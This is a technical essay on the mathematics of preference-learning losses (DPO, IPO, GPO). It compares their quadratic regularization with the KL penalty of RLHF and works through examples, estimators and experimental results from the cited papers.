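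*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* warns against confusing a truly deterministic preference with a single observed label, since the latter calls for a better estimate of the preference probability. This is sound statistical advice, but DPO alone does not produce that estimate. For an isolated pair with one label, minimizing the loss drives the margin to infinity whether or not the true preference is deterministic. A network can still learn intermediate probabilities by treating many similar pairs alike, as long as it does not memorize individual labels.

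RLHF has the same degenerate optimum in theory. Azar and colleagues suggest that it does better in practice because developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits the labels and its rewards stay finite even when a perfect fit would require infinite ones. Because the reward is bounded, the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, though early stopping can replace some of it.

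IPO avoids the problem by maximizing the win rate, which can't exceed 1. When two responses have equal reference probability and the preference is unanimous, IPO's optimal policy gives the preferred response probability σ(1/β) in the GPO notation. This probability is 52.5% at β = 10 and 73% at β = 1, while DPO's optimum is 100% in both cases. IPO therefore makes the distance from the reference controllable through β, but the values common in language-model training still permit a large distance. At β = 0.1, for example, the probability is 99.995%.

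### Gradients that fade and gradients that reverse

Agreement determines where a loss has its optimum, but training may stop long before reaching it. Tang and colleagues therefore consider what the gradient does once a margin has become very large. In their first case, the slope stays negative but shrinks towards zero, so the margin keeps rising more and more slowly. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses belong here. In the second case, the slope becomes zero or positive, and the margin stops or falls. This covers the hinge, truncated quadratic and squared losses. (The paper prints f'(ρ) ≤ 0 as the condition for the second case, but its description requires f'(ρ) ≥ 0.)

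Dividing each slope by its magnitude at v = 0 makes the six losses comparable:

| Loss | v = −4 | v = 2 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −1.96 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| Exponential | −54.6 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Savage | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.003 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | −5 | +1 | +3 |

Tang and colleagues count the fading gradient as regularization that remains in place. It does slow training considerably. Under plain gradient descent on a single pair, if equal gradients always move the margin by equal amounts, the logistic loss takes about 21 times as long to reach v = 4 as to reach v = 1, and about 52 times as long to reach v = 8 as to reach v = 4. But this slowing depends on the length of training and on the optimizer. Adam and RMSprop rescale gradients, which cancels part of the effect. A faded gradient also doesn't reduce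 a margin that updates on other pairs have inflated.

Among these losses, only the squared loss lowers an excessive margin even when every rater agrees with the recorded label. The other five push a pair's margin down only if some raters disagreed about that pair. A dissenting label turns a scaled margin of 4 into −4, so the column for v = −4 gives the strength of this downward push. For the logistic loss, the push from a dissenting label is about 55 times the push from a majority label when v = 4, so one dissenter among 56 raters is enough to hold v at 4. Without dissent, nothing in the logistic loss stops v from growing.

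The difference resembles an older one between logistic regression and support vector machines, which use the hinge loss. Tang and colleagues note that both methods find a similar boundary when a classifier can separate the two classes completely. Training with the hinge loss converges to the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, while with the logistic loss the predictions keep growing in magnitude towards infinity.

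### The three-action bandit

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a bandit problem, a choice among a few fixed actions with no prompt, which is small enough to follow completely. Their main example has three actions and three recorded comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The policy turns three adjustable numbers into probabilities. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

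DPO moved all the probability to action a, regardless of the regularization coefficient. IPO kept some probability on the other actions when regularization was strong. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with all six GPO losses, starting from a uniform reference. At β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses again moved all the probability to a, while the hinge, truncated quadratic and squared losses kept the policy closer to the reference.

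The squared loss has a target scaled margin of 1 for every pair, but the three pairs can't all meet it because the margin of a over c is the sum of the other two. The loss is smallest when the margin is ⅔ for each neighbouring pair and 4/3 for a over c, which corresponds to probabilities of 56% for a, 29% for b and 15% for c. Under the hinge loss, the pair a and c reaches the target first and stops contributing to the gradient, while the other two margins grow until they also reach 1. The probability of a is then about 67%. The truncated quadratic loss approaches the same point.

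The squared loss has one optimum, and training returns to it from either side. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses are zero for any policy whose margins all meet their targets, including policies arbitrarily close to always choosing *a*. Gradient training from the reference policy stops at the near edge of that region only because it reaches that edge first.

The result also depends on β. At β = 0.1, the optimal IPO policy in this bandit assigns 99.9% of the probability to action a, which is hard to distinguish from DPO's outcome. The experiment is clear evidence that DPO's β can't prevent a deterministic policy when labels never conflict, but it doesn't show that IPO stays near the reference at every setting.

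Azar and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, which they expect to be more common in real data. If a response has never won a comparison, DPO drives its probability to zero, again regardless of β. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, most responses appear rarely and many have no recorded win, such as a rejected response that appears in only one pair.

### Curvature over the whole range of margins

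The curvature ratio κ describes a loss at a single point, but Agarwal and colleagues derived a guarantee that depends on how curved the loss remains across all margins training can reach. They compare the trained policy π with a benchmark π*, the policy that minimizes the expected loss on every pair at once. They assume that the model can represent such a policy, which rules out the inconsistent triangles described above. For DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, π* is the optimal policy of the KL-penalized RLHF objective.

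If π has an expected loss within ε of the benchmark's, their theorem states that

KL(π*||π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½ exp(R) Cε/c,

where the left side is an average over prompts. R is a limit on the size of the margins, C measures how well the data cover the benchmark policy's responses, and c is the curvature constant. A sufficient condition for c is that the second derivative of the loss is at least c everywhere between −R and R.

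Curvature matters because different policies can have nearly the same loss where the loss is flat. The logistic loss is 0.0003 at v = 8 and practically zero at v = 16, so at β = 0.1, two policies can have almost the same loss on a pair even though their margins differ by 80. A policy may have nearly the minimum loss and still be far from the policy that attains it.

For the squared loss, c is the same at every R. The truncated quadratic loss has the same κ as the squared loss but satisfies the condition only for scaled margins below 1. For the logistic loss, c shrinks exponentially as R grows. Its curvature falls less when raters disagree. At the exact optimum for a pair, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the agreement rate. This is 0.24 at 60% agreement, close to the 0.25 at zero margin, but only 0.01 at 99%.

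The factor exp(R) remains for every loss, so the theorem becomes uninformative when margins grow large. The squared loss helps by keeping c constant and limiting R. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that its preference model, in which probabilities change linearly with reward, is less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

The experiments checked the theory on Reddit summarization, using a 770-million-parameter T5 model first fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The model was trained with the logistic and squared losses, each with and without the reference policy in the margin, at β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. A prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra model compared the resulting summaries with those of the initial policy. The logistic loss did best at β = 0.1. The squared loss showed no significant difference between the three values, and its reported results use β = 0.5.

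Both logistic variants improved until about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared-loss variants peaked after a similar number of steps but stayed much more stable, and the one that used the reference policy was consistently better than the one without it. For the logistic loss, leaving out the reference policy gave slightly better summaries early in training but worse ones after about 5,000 steps.

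The measurements at the end of training, for the variants with a reference policy, show how far the two losses had separated:

| Loss | β | Average margin | Scaled margin | Curvature there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.1 | 73.2 | 7.3 | 0.00066 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

At a scaled margin of 7.3, the logistic loss had only 1/380 of the curvature it has at zero margin. That margin is more than twice the radius of convergence, and the quadratic approximation there gives a loss of 3.7, but the true value is 0.0007. So in this run the expansion had stopped being accurate for DPO well before the end of training. The squared-loss margins had overshot their target of 2, but by comparatively little.

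Under the logistic loss, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell sharply, and the margin grew because the rejected ones fell faster. Both also fell under the squared loss, though much less. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the fall in log-probabilities caused the logistic variants' collapse, but they did not test this separately.

Because κβ was 0.05 for the logistic runs and 0.5 for the squared ones, the squared loss had ten times the regularization near zero margin, so some of the gap in margins would have appeared even without any difference in the tails. This is less of a concern for the quality results. In the search over β, the squared loss did about as well at β = 0.1, where its κβ is only twice that of the logistic runs, and raising β to 0.5 or 1 did not make the logistic loss the better choice. These results support the explanation from tail behaviour,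 but they come from one task, one model size and one automated judge.

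## The quadratic penalty and the KL divergence compared

The quadratic term of the expansion and the KL penalty of RLHF both pull the policy towards its reference, but they measure distance differently. The quadratic penalty compares the log-ratios w of two responses in the data, while the KL divergence averages w over the policy's own samples. If the data come from the reference, the two are proportional when the policy is close to it. Further away, either can be a hundred times larger than the other.

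### The penalty as a variance

Suppose both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ. Since the penalty does not depend on the labels,

½ E[ρ²] = ½ E[(w(y₁) − w(y₂))²] = E[w²] − (E[w])² = Var_μ(w).

The quadratic penalty is the variance of the log-ratio under the data distribution. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so with many prompts the penalty is the variance within each prompt, averaged over prompts.

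Like the margins themselves, this variance ignores any change that all responses share.

Many datasets take the preferred responses from one source, such as a stronger model, and the rejected ones from another. Let the log-ratios have mean m_w and variance V_w in the first source, and m_l and V_l in the second. If the draws are still independent,

½ E[ρ²] = ½ (V_w + V_l) + ½ (m_w − m_l)².

The last term is new, and it penalizes the average margin, m_w − m_l, which the linear term raises. If training raises every preferred log-ratio by 2 and lowers every rejected one by 2, both variances are zero but the penalty is 8, twice the variance of the log-ratios pooled across all responses.

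Dependence between the two responses has the opposite effect. When the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one, their log-ratios tend to rise and fall together, and the penalty shrinks by their covariance. A change that shifts both log-ratios equally adds nothing to the penalty.

### The KL divergence near the reference

The policy can be written as π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w(y)). Its probabilities sum to one, so the average of exp(w) under the reference is 1. Expanding the exponential to second order gives

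E_ref[w] ≈ −½ E_ref[w²].

The KL divergence is the average of w under the policy, which is the average of w exp(w) under the reference. To the same order,

KL(π||π_ref) ≈ E_ref[w] + E_ref[w²] ≈ ½ E_ref[w²] ≈ ½ Var_ref(w).

The last step drops the square of the mean, which is fourth order. The quadratic penalty is therefore about twice the KL divergence if the data come from the reference policy.

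This factor of 2 determines how strongly each offline loss weighs the KL divergence at the start of training. DPO's quadratic term is β²/4 times the penalty, or about (β²/2) KL. Adding the linear term gives

−(β/2) E[ρ] + (β²/2) KL = −(β/2) (E[ρ] − β KL).

When the Bradley–Terry model holds and reward differences are small, E[ρ] is approximately the increase in expected reward. The expression in brackets is then the RLHF objective with the same β, up to a constant. For a general loss, the coefficient of the KL divergence is 2κβ, which is 2β for IPO.

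The factor of 2 requires μ = π_ref, even for tiny changes. Suppose the reference gives two responses probability 0.5 each, but they appear in the data 90% and 10% of the time. For a small difference d between their log-ratios, the KL divergence is about 0.125d² and the quadratic penalty is 0.09d², which is 0.72 times the KL divergence.

### Two different conditions for being small

With two responses, an even reference and data drawn from it, the half-variance of w is d²/8. It tracks the KL divergence closely at first and then leaves it behind:

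| Policy | d | KL divergence | Half the variance of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.41 | 0.0201 | 0.0206 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 2.20 | 0.368 | 0.603 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 4.60 | 0.637 | 2.64 |

The quadratic penalty is twice the last column if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. Half of those pairs contain the same response twice and have a margin of zero. If the dataset always pairs the two different responses, the penalty is four times the last column. With n equally likely responses, excluding duplicates multiplies the penalty by n/(n − 1), which makes little difference for language models.

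An exact formula shows where the gap comes from. Let π_t be the distribution proportional to π_ref^(1−t) π^t, which moves from the reference at t = 0 to the policy at t = 1. Then

KL(π||π_ref) = ∫₀¹ t Var_t(w) dt,

where Var_t is the variance under π_t. The weights t integrate to ½, so the KL divergence is half an average of variances along the path from the reference to the policy. The half-variance under π_ref uses only the starting point. In the table, the distribution becomes more lopsided along the path and the variance falls, so the starting point gives too high a value.

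The quadratic penalty can also underestimate the KL divergence. Suppose the reference gives a response probability 0.001 and training raises it to 0.5. The KL divergence is 2.76, but half the variance of the log-ratio under π_ref is only 0.024, about 116 times smaller. The response has a large log-ratio but contributes little to this variance because π_ref almost never produces it. An RLHF run would sample the response from the trained policy half the time, so its KL penalty would reflect the large log-ratio.

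The loss is nearly quadratic when βρ is small, whereas the quadratic penalty is nearly proportional to the KL divergence when ρ itself is small.

With β = 0.1 and a margin of 10, the scaled margin is 1, where DPO's loss is still close to its quadratic approximation, so the first condition roughly holds. The second does not. In the two-response example, a difference of 10 gives the responses probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.00005. The KL divergence is then 0.693, while the half-variance is 12.5, about 18 times as large. Even at a difference of 1, the half-variance is about 13% higher than the KL divergence.

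When β = 0.1, DPO still behaves like a squared loss for margins between about 1 and 10, but the square no longer measures the KL divergence. Lowering β widens this range because its upper end is near 1/β. Agarwal and colleagues measured an average margin of 73 at the end of DPO training, which is above both limits.

### Gradients on samples from the current policy

The quadratic penalty and the KL divergence have different values, but if the responses come from the current policy, they have the same gradient, which is what training follows.

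Write ∇ for the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. The reference is fixed, so ∇w(y) = ∇log π(y). The policy's probabilities always sum to one, so the average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's own samples is zero:

E_π[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The KL divergence is the sum of π(y)w(y). Its gradient has one part from the changing probabilities and one from the changing log-ratios, and the second part vanishes:

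∇KL = Σ w(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇w(y) = E_π[w(y) ∇log π(y)].

Now take half the variance of w under some fixed distribution ν. Its gradient is

∇ ½Var_ν(w) = E_ν[w(y) ∇log π(y)] − E_ν[w(y)] E_ν[∇log π(y)].

If ν equals the current policy, the last factor is zero and only the KL gradient remains. This result is exact at any distance between the policy and the reference, whereas the match between values is an approximation.

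Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) proved the result in *VarGrad* for variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to one that is too complicated to compute. They call half the variance of the log-ratio the log-variance loss. They also warn that the sampling distribution must stay fixed during differentiation and be set equal to the policy only afterwards.

The table gives derivatives for the two-response example with respect to d, the difference between the two log-ratios. A positive value means gradient descent moves the policy back towards the reference.

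| Policy | KL; also half-variance, samples from π held fixed | Half-variance under π, sampling differentiated too | Half-variance under π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.101 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.198 | 0.024 | 0.549 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.045 | −0.057 | 1.149 |

The sign in the middle column eventually changes because a policy can reduce the variance of w under its own distribution by almost always giving the same response. Differentiating through the sampling therefore ends up rewarding collapse. In the last column, where the data come from the reference, the quadratic penalty pulls the policy back 25 times as hard as the KL penalty at (0.99, 0.01). The KL gradient is small there because changing d barely changes the probabilities.

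Richter and colleagues' practical algorithm draws several samples from the current distribution, treats them as constants and differentiates half the empirical variance of their log-ratios. With two samples, this quantity is ¼(w(y₁) − w(y₂))², or ¼ρ², so an on-policy preference pair is the smallest batch from which the method can estimate the KL gradient. Subtracting one log-ratio from the other also reduces noise in some settings, and Richter and colleagues show that it is close to the best of its kind when the KL divergence is very small or very large.

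### A missing factor of 2

Tang and colleagues use the on-policy result to explain how offline regularization differs from the KL penalty. They state that the KL gradient equals the average gradient of ½ρ² over pairs sampled from the policy. The right-hand side is in fact twice the left-hand side. The correct identity is

∇KL = E[∇ ¼ρ²], with both responses sampled from π and held fixed.

The error is in the derivation, where the appendix gives the gradient of ½ρ² as ½ρ∇ρ instead of ρ∇ρ. The appendix later shows correctly that the average of ½ρ² over on-policy pairs is the full variance of w, but the theorem it cites from Richter and colleagues concerns half the variance. The version that Tang and colleagues published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning contains the same error.

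The paper's qualitative conclusion still holds, because a constant factor does not change the direction of the gradient. But the factor matters when converting β into a KL coefficient. With on-policy pairs, the quadratic term of DPO contributes (β²/2)∇KL to the gradient, and the printed identity would give half that.

### The squared estimator in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for language models has its own version of this result. Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses, often with one of three formulas that John Schulman proposed in an informal note. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, list them under their usual names, k1, k2 and k3. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what happens when a developer uses each formula as a loss and differentiates it:

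| Estimator | Formula | Average over the policy's samples | Average gradient as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | w | KL(π‖π_ref) | zero |
| k2 | ½w² | only approximately KL(π‖π_ref) | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) |
| k3 | exp(−w) − 1 + w | KL(π‖π_ref) | ∇KL(π_ref‖π) |

k2 is the only biased estimator of the three, but it is also the only one whose gradient, w∇log π, averages to the KL gradient. The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which averages to zero and adds only noise. The gradient of k3 averages to the gradient of the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, which is also smallest at the reference but leads to a different policy once a reward is added.

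In small experiments where the exact gradient was available, Tang and Munos started a policy far from its target and minimized each loss. The KL divergence rose under k1 and fell under k3, though more slowly than under the correct gradient.

On the policy's own samples, k2 and the quadratic penalty have the same average gradient apart from the factor of 2. The penalty squares the difference between two values of w, whereas k2 squares w itself. Using the difference adds a term to the average gradient, but that term is a multiple of E_π[∇log π], which is zero.

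The quadratic penalty and the KL divergence must both use the log-ratio of the whole response for this comparison to hold. Many training programs compute a separate KL loss for each token and add them up. Tang and Munos point out that this gives at best part of the gradient, because an early token also affects which tokens come later. Yao and colleagues derive the missing part, a sum of the log-ratios of all later tokens. Preference losses avoid this because w(y) is a sum over the whole response, and squaring the margin keeps the cross terms between tokens.

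An incorrect KL gradient appears to matter in practice. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, placing k1 or k3 in either the loss or the reward. Only k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. Training with it was stable and produced better models, both on mathematics and on out-of-domain college science questions. Putting k1 in the loss caused instability at several values of β, and training collapsed with k3 in the reward. However, k3 in the loss was stable despite its incorrect gradient, so bias alone doesn't predict instability.

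Shah and colleagues did not include k2 in their study. But k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same average gradient, E_π[w∇log π], when both are computed over whole responses. The study's favourable result for k1 in the reward is therefore indirect evidence for k2 in the loss.

All of this changes when the samples come from somewhere else. On data from a fixed distribution μ, the gradient of k2 is E_μ[w∇log π], and half the quadratic penalty has the gradient

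E_μ[w∇log π] − E_μ[w] E_μ[∇log π].

The gradients of k2 and the quadratic penalty no longer match, and in general neither equals the KL gradient. If the log-probabilities of all the responses in the data fall by the same amount, k2 pushes them back up, while the quadratic penalty does not change.

In principle, weighting each sample by π(y)/μ(y) corrects for the difference in distribution. Shah and colleagues note that these weights are very noisy for long sequences. μ(y) is also often unknown for preference datasets.

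A biased penalty can still be useful. Shah and colleagues also trained models on responses sampled from older versions of the policy, where all of their KL configurations have biased gradients, and found that KL regularization could still stabilize training. But those samples came from earlier in the same run, whereas a preference dataset may come from entirely different models, so this result is only limited evidence that a biased penalty would help there.

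Two objectives can have different gradients and still share an optimum. According to *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), fitting log-ratios by regression and minimizing a KL divergence lead to the same optimum when the policy is unrestricted, but not within a restricted class of models. The optimum also depends on the form of the objective. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) adds a squared log-ratio penalty to a weighted likelihood on off-policy samples, and the resulting optimum is not in general the exponential policy of RLHF.

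### A penalty with minima away from the reference

With off-policy data, reducing the quadratic penalty can even increase the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues constructed an example in which each response is a single number. The reference is a mixture of three bell curves centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The data distribution consists of three narrower curves at randomly chosen positions between −1 and 1. The policy is a copy of the reference shifted by c, the only trainable parameter.

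Both the KL divergence and the quadratic penalty are zero at c = 0. Tang and colleagues estimated them from 2,000 samples for shifts between −1 and 1 and found that the penalty had several other minima, some far from zero. Gradient descent on the penalty could settle in one of these and never return to the reference.

The mechanism is easier to see in a simpler dataset with the same reference. Half the data lies close to 0 and half close to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each cluster. At a shift of 0.8, the policy's first peak sits on the reference's second peak, and its second peak on the reference's third. The policy therefore gives both clusters nearly the same density as the reference does, with log-ratios of −0.29 and +0.29, and the penalty is only 0.08. But the policy's third peak has moved to 1.6, where the reference has almost no probability, so the KL divergence is about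 9.6.

At a shift of 0.3, the penalty is about 2.2 and the KL divergence is about 4. Increasing the shift to 0.8 cuts the penalty by more than 95% but more than doubles the KL divergence. The penalty has a strict local minimum at 0.8.

Tang and colleagues needed no more than five random draws to find their example, so such minima are easy to produce in this setting, but the setting is very restrictive. A policy with one parameter can't correct the third peak without disturbing the other two, whereas a language model can adjust different responses more independently. Training also starts at the reference, where the penalty pulls in the right direction, so the false minima matter only if the preference term first pushes the policy far enough away. The example proves that a lower penalty does not guarantee a lower KL divergence, but it does not show how often this happens in language models.

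### DPO with rejected responses from the current policy

Between fully offline data and fully on-policy data lies a mixed case in which the preferred responses are fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, analysed it and concluded that DPO then approximately reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, plus a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning simply raises the log-probability of given responses. Their approximation for the gradient is

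∇L ≈ (β/2) ∇(−E_*[log π(y)] + (β/2) KL),

where L is the DPO loss and E_* is the average over the fixed distribution of preferred responses.

The derivation starts from the small-margin form of DPO's gradient, in which each pair has the weight β(½ − βρ/4). Since the rejected responses come from the policy, the average of their ∇log π is zero, and the constant ½ leaves only the fine-tuning term. Multiplying out the part with ρ, and using the independence of the two responses, gives two more terms:

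∇L ≈ −(β/2) E_*[∇log π(y)] + (β²/4) ∇KL + (β²/4) E_*[(w(y) − KL) ∇log π(y)].

The KL gradient comes from the rejected responses, by the same identity as before. Pan and colleagues absorb the last term, which comes from the preferred responses, into the fine-tuning term as a small correction to the factor of ½, which they drop when β is small.

That step is inconsistent as an expansion in β. The absorbed term has the same factor, β²/4, as the retained KL term, so making β smaller does not make one negligible relative to the other. The absorbed term's weight also depends on the response, so it is not a single correction factor.

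The size of the absorbed term relative to the KL term depends on the policy. In the two-response example, suppose the first response is always preferred. At a policy of (0.6, 0.4), the KL gradient is 0.097 and the absorbed term, without its factor of β²/4, is 0.065, about two thirds as large. At (0.9, 0.1), the KL gradient is 0.198 and the absorbed term, again without that factor, is 0.022, about a ninth as large.

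The absorbed term changes the weight on each preferred response from β/2 to

β [½ − (β/4)(w(y) − KL)].

A preferred response whose log-ratio has risen well above the KL divergence receives a weaker push. With β = 0.1 and a gap of 10, the push is half its initial strength. This weakening is the preferred responses' share of the quadratic penalty, and it further restrains the policy from fitting them closely. If the policy also generated the preferred responses, the absorbed term would become a second KL gradient, and the two would sum to the (β²/2)∇KL found earlier.

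Pan and colleagues expect the correction to strengthen the fine-tuning term, because the rejected responses come from the policy and should have the higher log-ratios. The opposite is more likely if training works as intended, because training then raises the log-ratios of the preferred responses above the policy's average, as in the two-response example. Their expectation would hold if the log-probabilities of preferred responses fell during training, as Agarwal and colleagues observed with offline data.

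Fine-tuning still dominates as long as margins are modest. At the β of 0.1 used in the experiments, the KL gradient and the absorbed term each have only one twentieth of the weight of the fine-tuning gradient.

To test the prediction, Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. They used the best available response to each of 4,603 prompts in the Open Assistant 2 dataset and 41,633 in UltraFeedback. One version received more fine-tuning on these responses, and the other received DPO with rejected responses from the current policy. The scores below average three runs on benchmarks for conversation (AlpacaEval 2), general knowledge (MMLU), following instructions (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and mathematics (GSM8K).

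| Data and method | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2, fine-tuning | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2, online DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-tuning | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback, online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

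The two methods produced very similar models, even in cases where both made the starting model worse. DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons, but usually by less than one point and never by more than 1.8. Fine-tuning used twice DPO's peak learning rate, so the runs differed in more than the loss.

The similarity supports the claim about fine-tuning but provides little evidence about the KL term. Benchmark scores do not measure how far a policy has moved from its reference, and the comparison included no run that combined fine-tuning with an explicit KL penalty. Such a run could have separated the effect of the KL term from that of the term the approximation absorbs.

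A more accurate KL gradient also did not lead to better scores. In the same study, ordinary offline DPO with the same preferred responses and the worst available rejected ones beat online DPO in eight of ten comparisons. On UltraFeedback, for example, it scored 62.2 on TruthfulQA, against 58.0 for the online version. The rejected responses differed in quality as well as origin, so the result is not evidence against KL regularization itself, but it shows that a dataset can give a worse approximation to the KL gradient and still train a better model.

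## When the two penalties lead to the same optimal policy

Rafailov et al. derived DPO, and Azar et al. derived IPO, as exact solutions of a problem with a KL penalty. The quadratic penalty can differ from the KL divergence by a factor of a hundred, and on off-policy data one can fall while the other rises. The two penalties can still lead to the same optimal policy because the offline losses also replace the reward term of RLHF, and at the optimum this change cancels the change in penalty.

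### The minimizer of the expanded loss

Suppose again that both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ. The average margin is then E[ρ] = 4 E[(r(y) − ½) w(y)], where r is the win rate. The average win rate over μ is exactly ½, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The average margin is therefore four times a covariance, and the quadratic penalty is a variance, so the expanded loss becomes

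E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + 4f'(0)β Cov_μ(r, w) + f''(0)β² Var_μ(w).

Completing the square gives

f''(0)β² Var_μ(w − 2r/(κβ)) + terms that do not depend on the policy.

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if the quantity inside has the same value for every response that μ can produce. If μ covers all responses, the minimizer has w(y) = 2r(y)/(κβ) + constant, which means

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(2r(y)/(κβ)).

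This is the RLHF solution with the win rate as the reward and κβ/2 as the KL coefficient. The weights in μ affect the size of the penalty for each deviation from this policy, but not where the variance is zero. However, the win rate itself depends on these weights.

For IPO, κ = 1 and β = 2τ, so the coefficient is τ, as in the original IPO objective. The squared loss equals its second-order Taylor expansion, so the result is exact for IPO at any margin.

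For DPO, κ = ½ and the formula gives π_ref exp(4r/β), where r is the win rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the exact solution is π_ref exp(R/β), where R is the Bradley–Terry reward. The two agree when reward differences are small, because r(y) ≈ ½ + ¼(R(y) − average R). If two responses are equally common in the data and their rewards differ by 1, their win rates are 0.616 and 0.384. The formula then gives a difference of 0.92/β between their log-ratios, while the exact difference is 1/β. At a reward difference of 3, the formula gives 1.81/β and the exact difference is 3/β.

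Azar and colleagues proved that the IPO solution is unique when μ and π_ref cover the same responses. If the policy can set each response's unnormalized log-probability freely, the loss is convex in these values for every convex f (and quadratic for IPO), because margins are differences between them. Every local minimum is therefore also a global one, unlike in the earlier example with three bell curves.

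### The exact equivalence theorem

Theorem 1 of the GPO paper by Tang and colleagues is a more general result that needs no Taylor expansion. It applies when the same f is used on reward differences to train a reward model and on scaled margins to train a policy. The policy that globally minimizes the offline loss is then the RLHF optimum, with KL coefficient β, for a reward function that globally minimizes the reward-model loss.

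Any reward function R defines a policy proportional to π_ref exp(R/β), and for that policy R(y) = βw(y) + constant. Both losses depend only on differences between two responses, so the constant cancels and the losses are equal. Minimizing over rewards is therefore equivalent to minimizing over policies.

The reward in the theorem depends on f. For an isolated pair with 75% agreement, the learned reward difference is 1.10 under the logistic and Savage losses, 1 under the hinge loss, 0.55 under the exponential loss, and 0.5 under the squared and truncated quadratic losses. Each resulting policy is an exact RLHF optimum, but for a different reward. (Tang and colleagues describe the reward learned by the squared loss as the win rate plus a constant. With their version of the loss, it is twice the win rate plus a constant.)

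Being a KL-regularized optimum does not limit how far a policy has moved from the reference, because any policy that covers the same responses as the reference is the RLHF optimum for some reward, namely βw(y). The theorem therefore implies meaningful regularization only if the learned reward is reasonable. It applies even to the hinge loss, which has no quadratic term at zero margin.

The proof assumes that a global minimum exists, that training finds it, and that the policy can represent π_ref exp(R/β) for whatever reward R minimizes the loss. For DPO, no global minimum exists when preferences are unanimous. The data must also cover every response, or many policies will share the minimum.

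Real datasets also need enough comparisons linking the responses. If raters compare A only with B and C only with D, the loss does not determine how A compares with C. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identifies this connectivity and the strength of the preferences as two factors that govern how efficiently a model learns from comparisons.

### Why a true KL penalty can miss the optimum

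Write c = κβ/2 for the KL coefficient and g(y) = r(y) − c w(y) for a response's win rate minus its penalty. Up to a positive factor, gradient descent on the expanded loss moves the parameters along

Cov_μ(g, ∇log π),

while RLHF moves them along

Cov_π(g, ∇log π).

The expressions differ only in the distribution they average over. Both are zero when g is constant, which is the condition for the shared optimum.

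Now suppose a developer takes the reward term from recorded data but computes the true KL penalty from the policy. The update is then Cov_μ(r, ∇log π) − c∇KL. At the RLHF optimum, cw equals r plus a constant, and since ∇KL is a covariance under π, the update equals

Cov_μ(r, ∇log π) − Cov_π(r, ∇log π).

This is generally not zero unless μ equals the optimal policy, so training moves away from the optimum even if it starts there.

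This can fail badly even with two responses. Suppose their rewards are 1 and 0, and the reference and the data both split evenly between them. Let d be the difference between their log-ratios, which is 1/c at the optimum. The reward term computed from the data pushes d up with constant strength ¼. The KL penalty pulls it down with strength c π(y₁)π(y₂)d, which never exceeds 0.224c because the product of the probabilities shrinks as the policy favors one response more. At c = 2 the two balance when the better response has probability 63.1%, close to the correct 62.2%. At c = 1 the correct probability is 73.1%, but the push of ¼ exceeds the largest possible pull, 0.224, so training drives the probability towards 100%.

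The gradient of the squared penalty on the same data has magnitude cd/4, so it balances the reward gradient at d = 1/c for every c. On-policy training also reaches this point, because its reward gradient shrinks along with its KL gradient. The squared penalty is therefore the right one to combine with the reward term on data from μ, although it measures the KL divergence less accurately.

At the RLHF optimum, the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response to a prompt. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO), which minimizes half the variance of that difference. AGRO works with any numerical reward, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. If the reward is the win rate and β equals c, its off-policy loss is the expanded GPO loss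 up to a scale factor and a constant.

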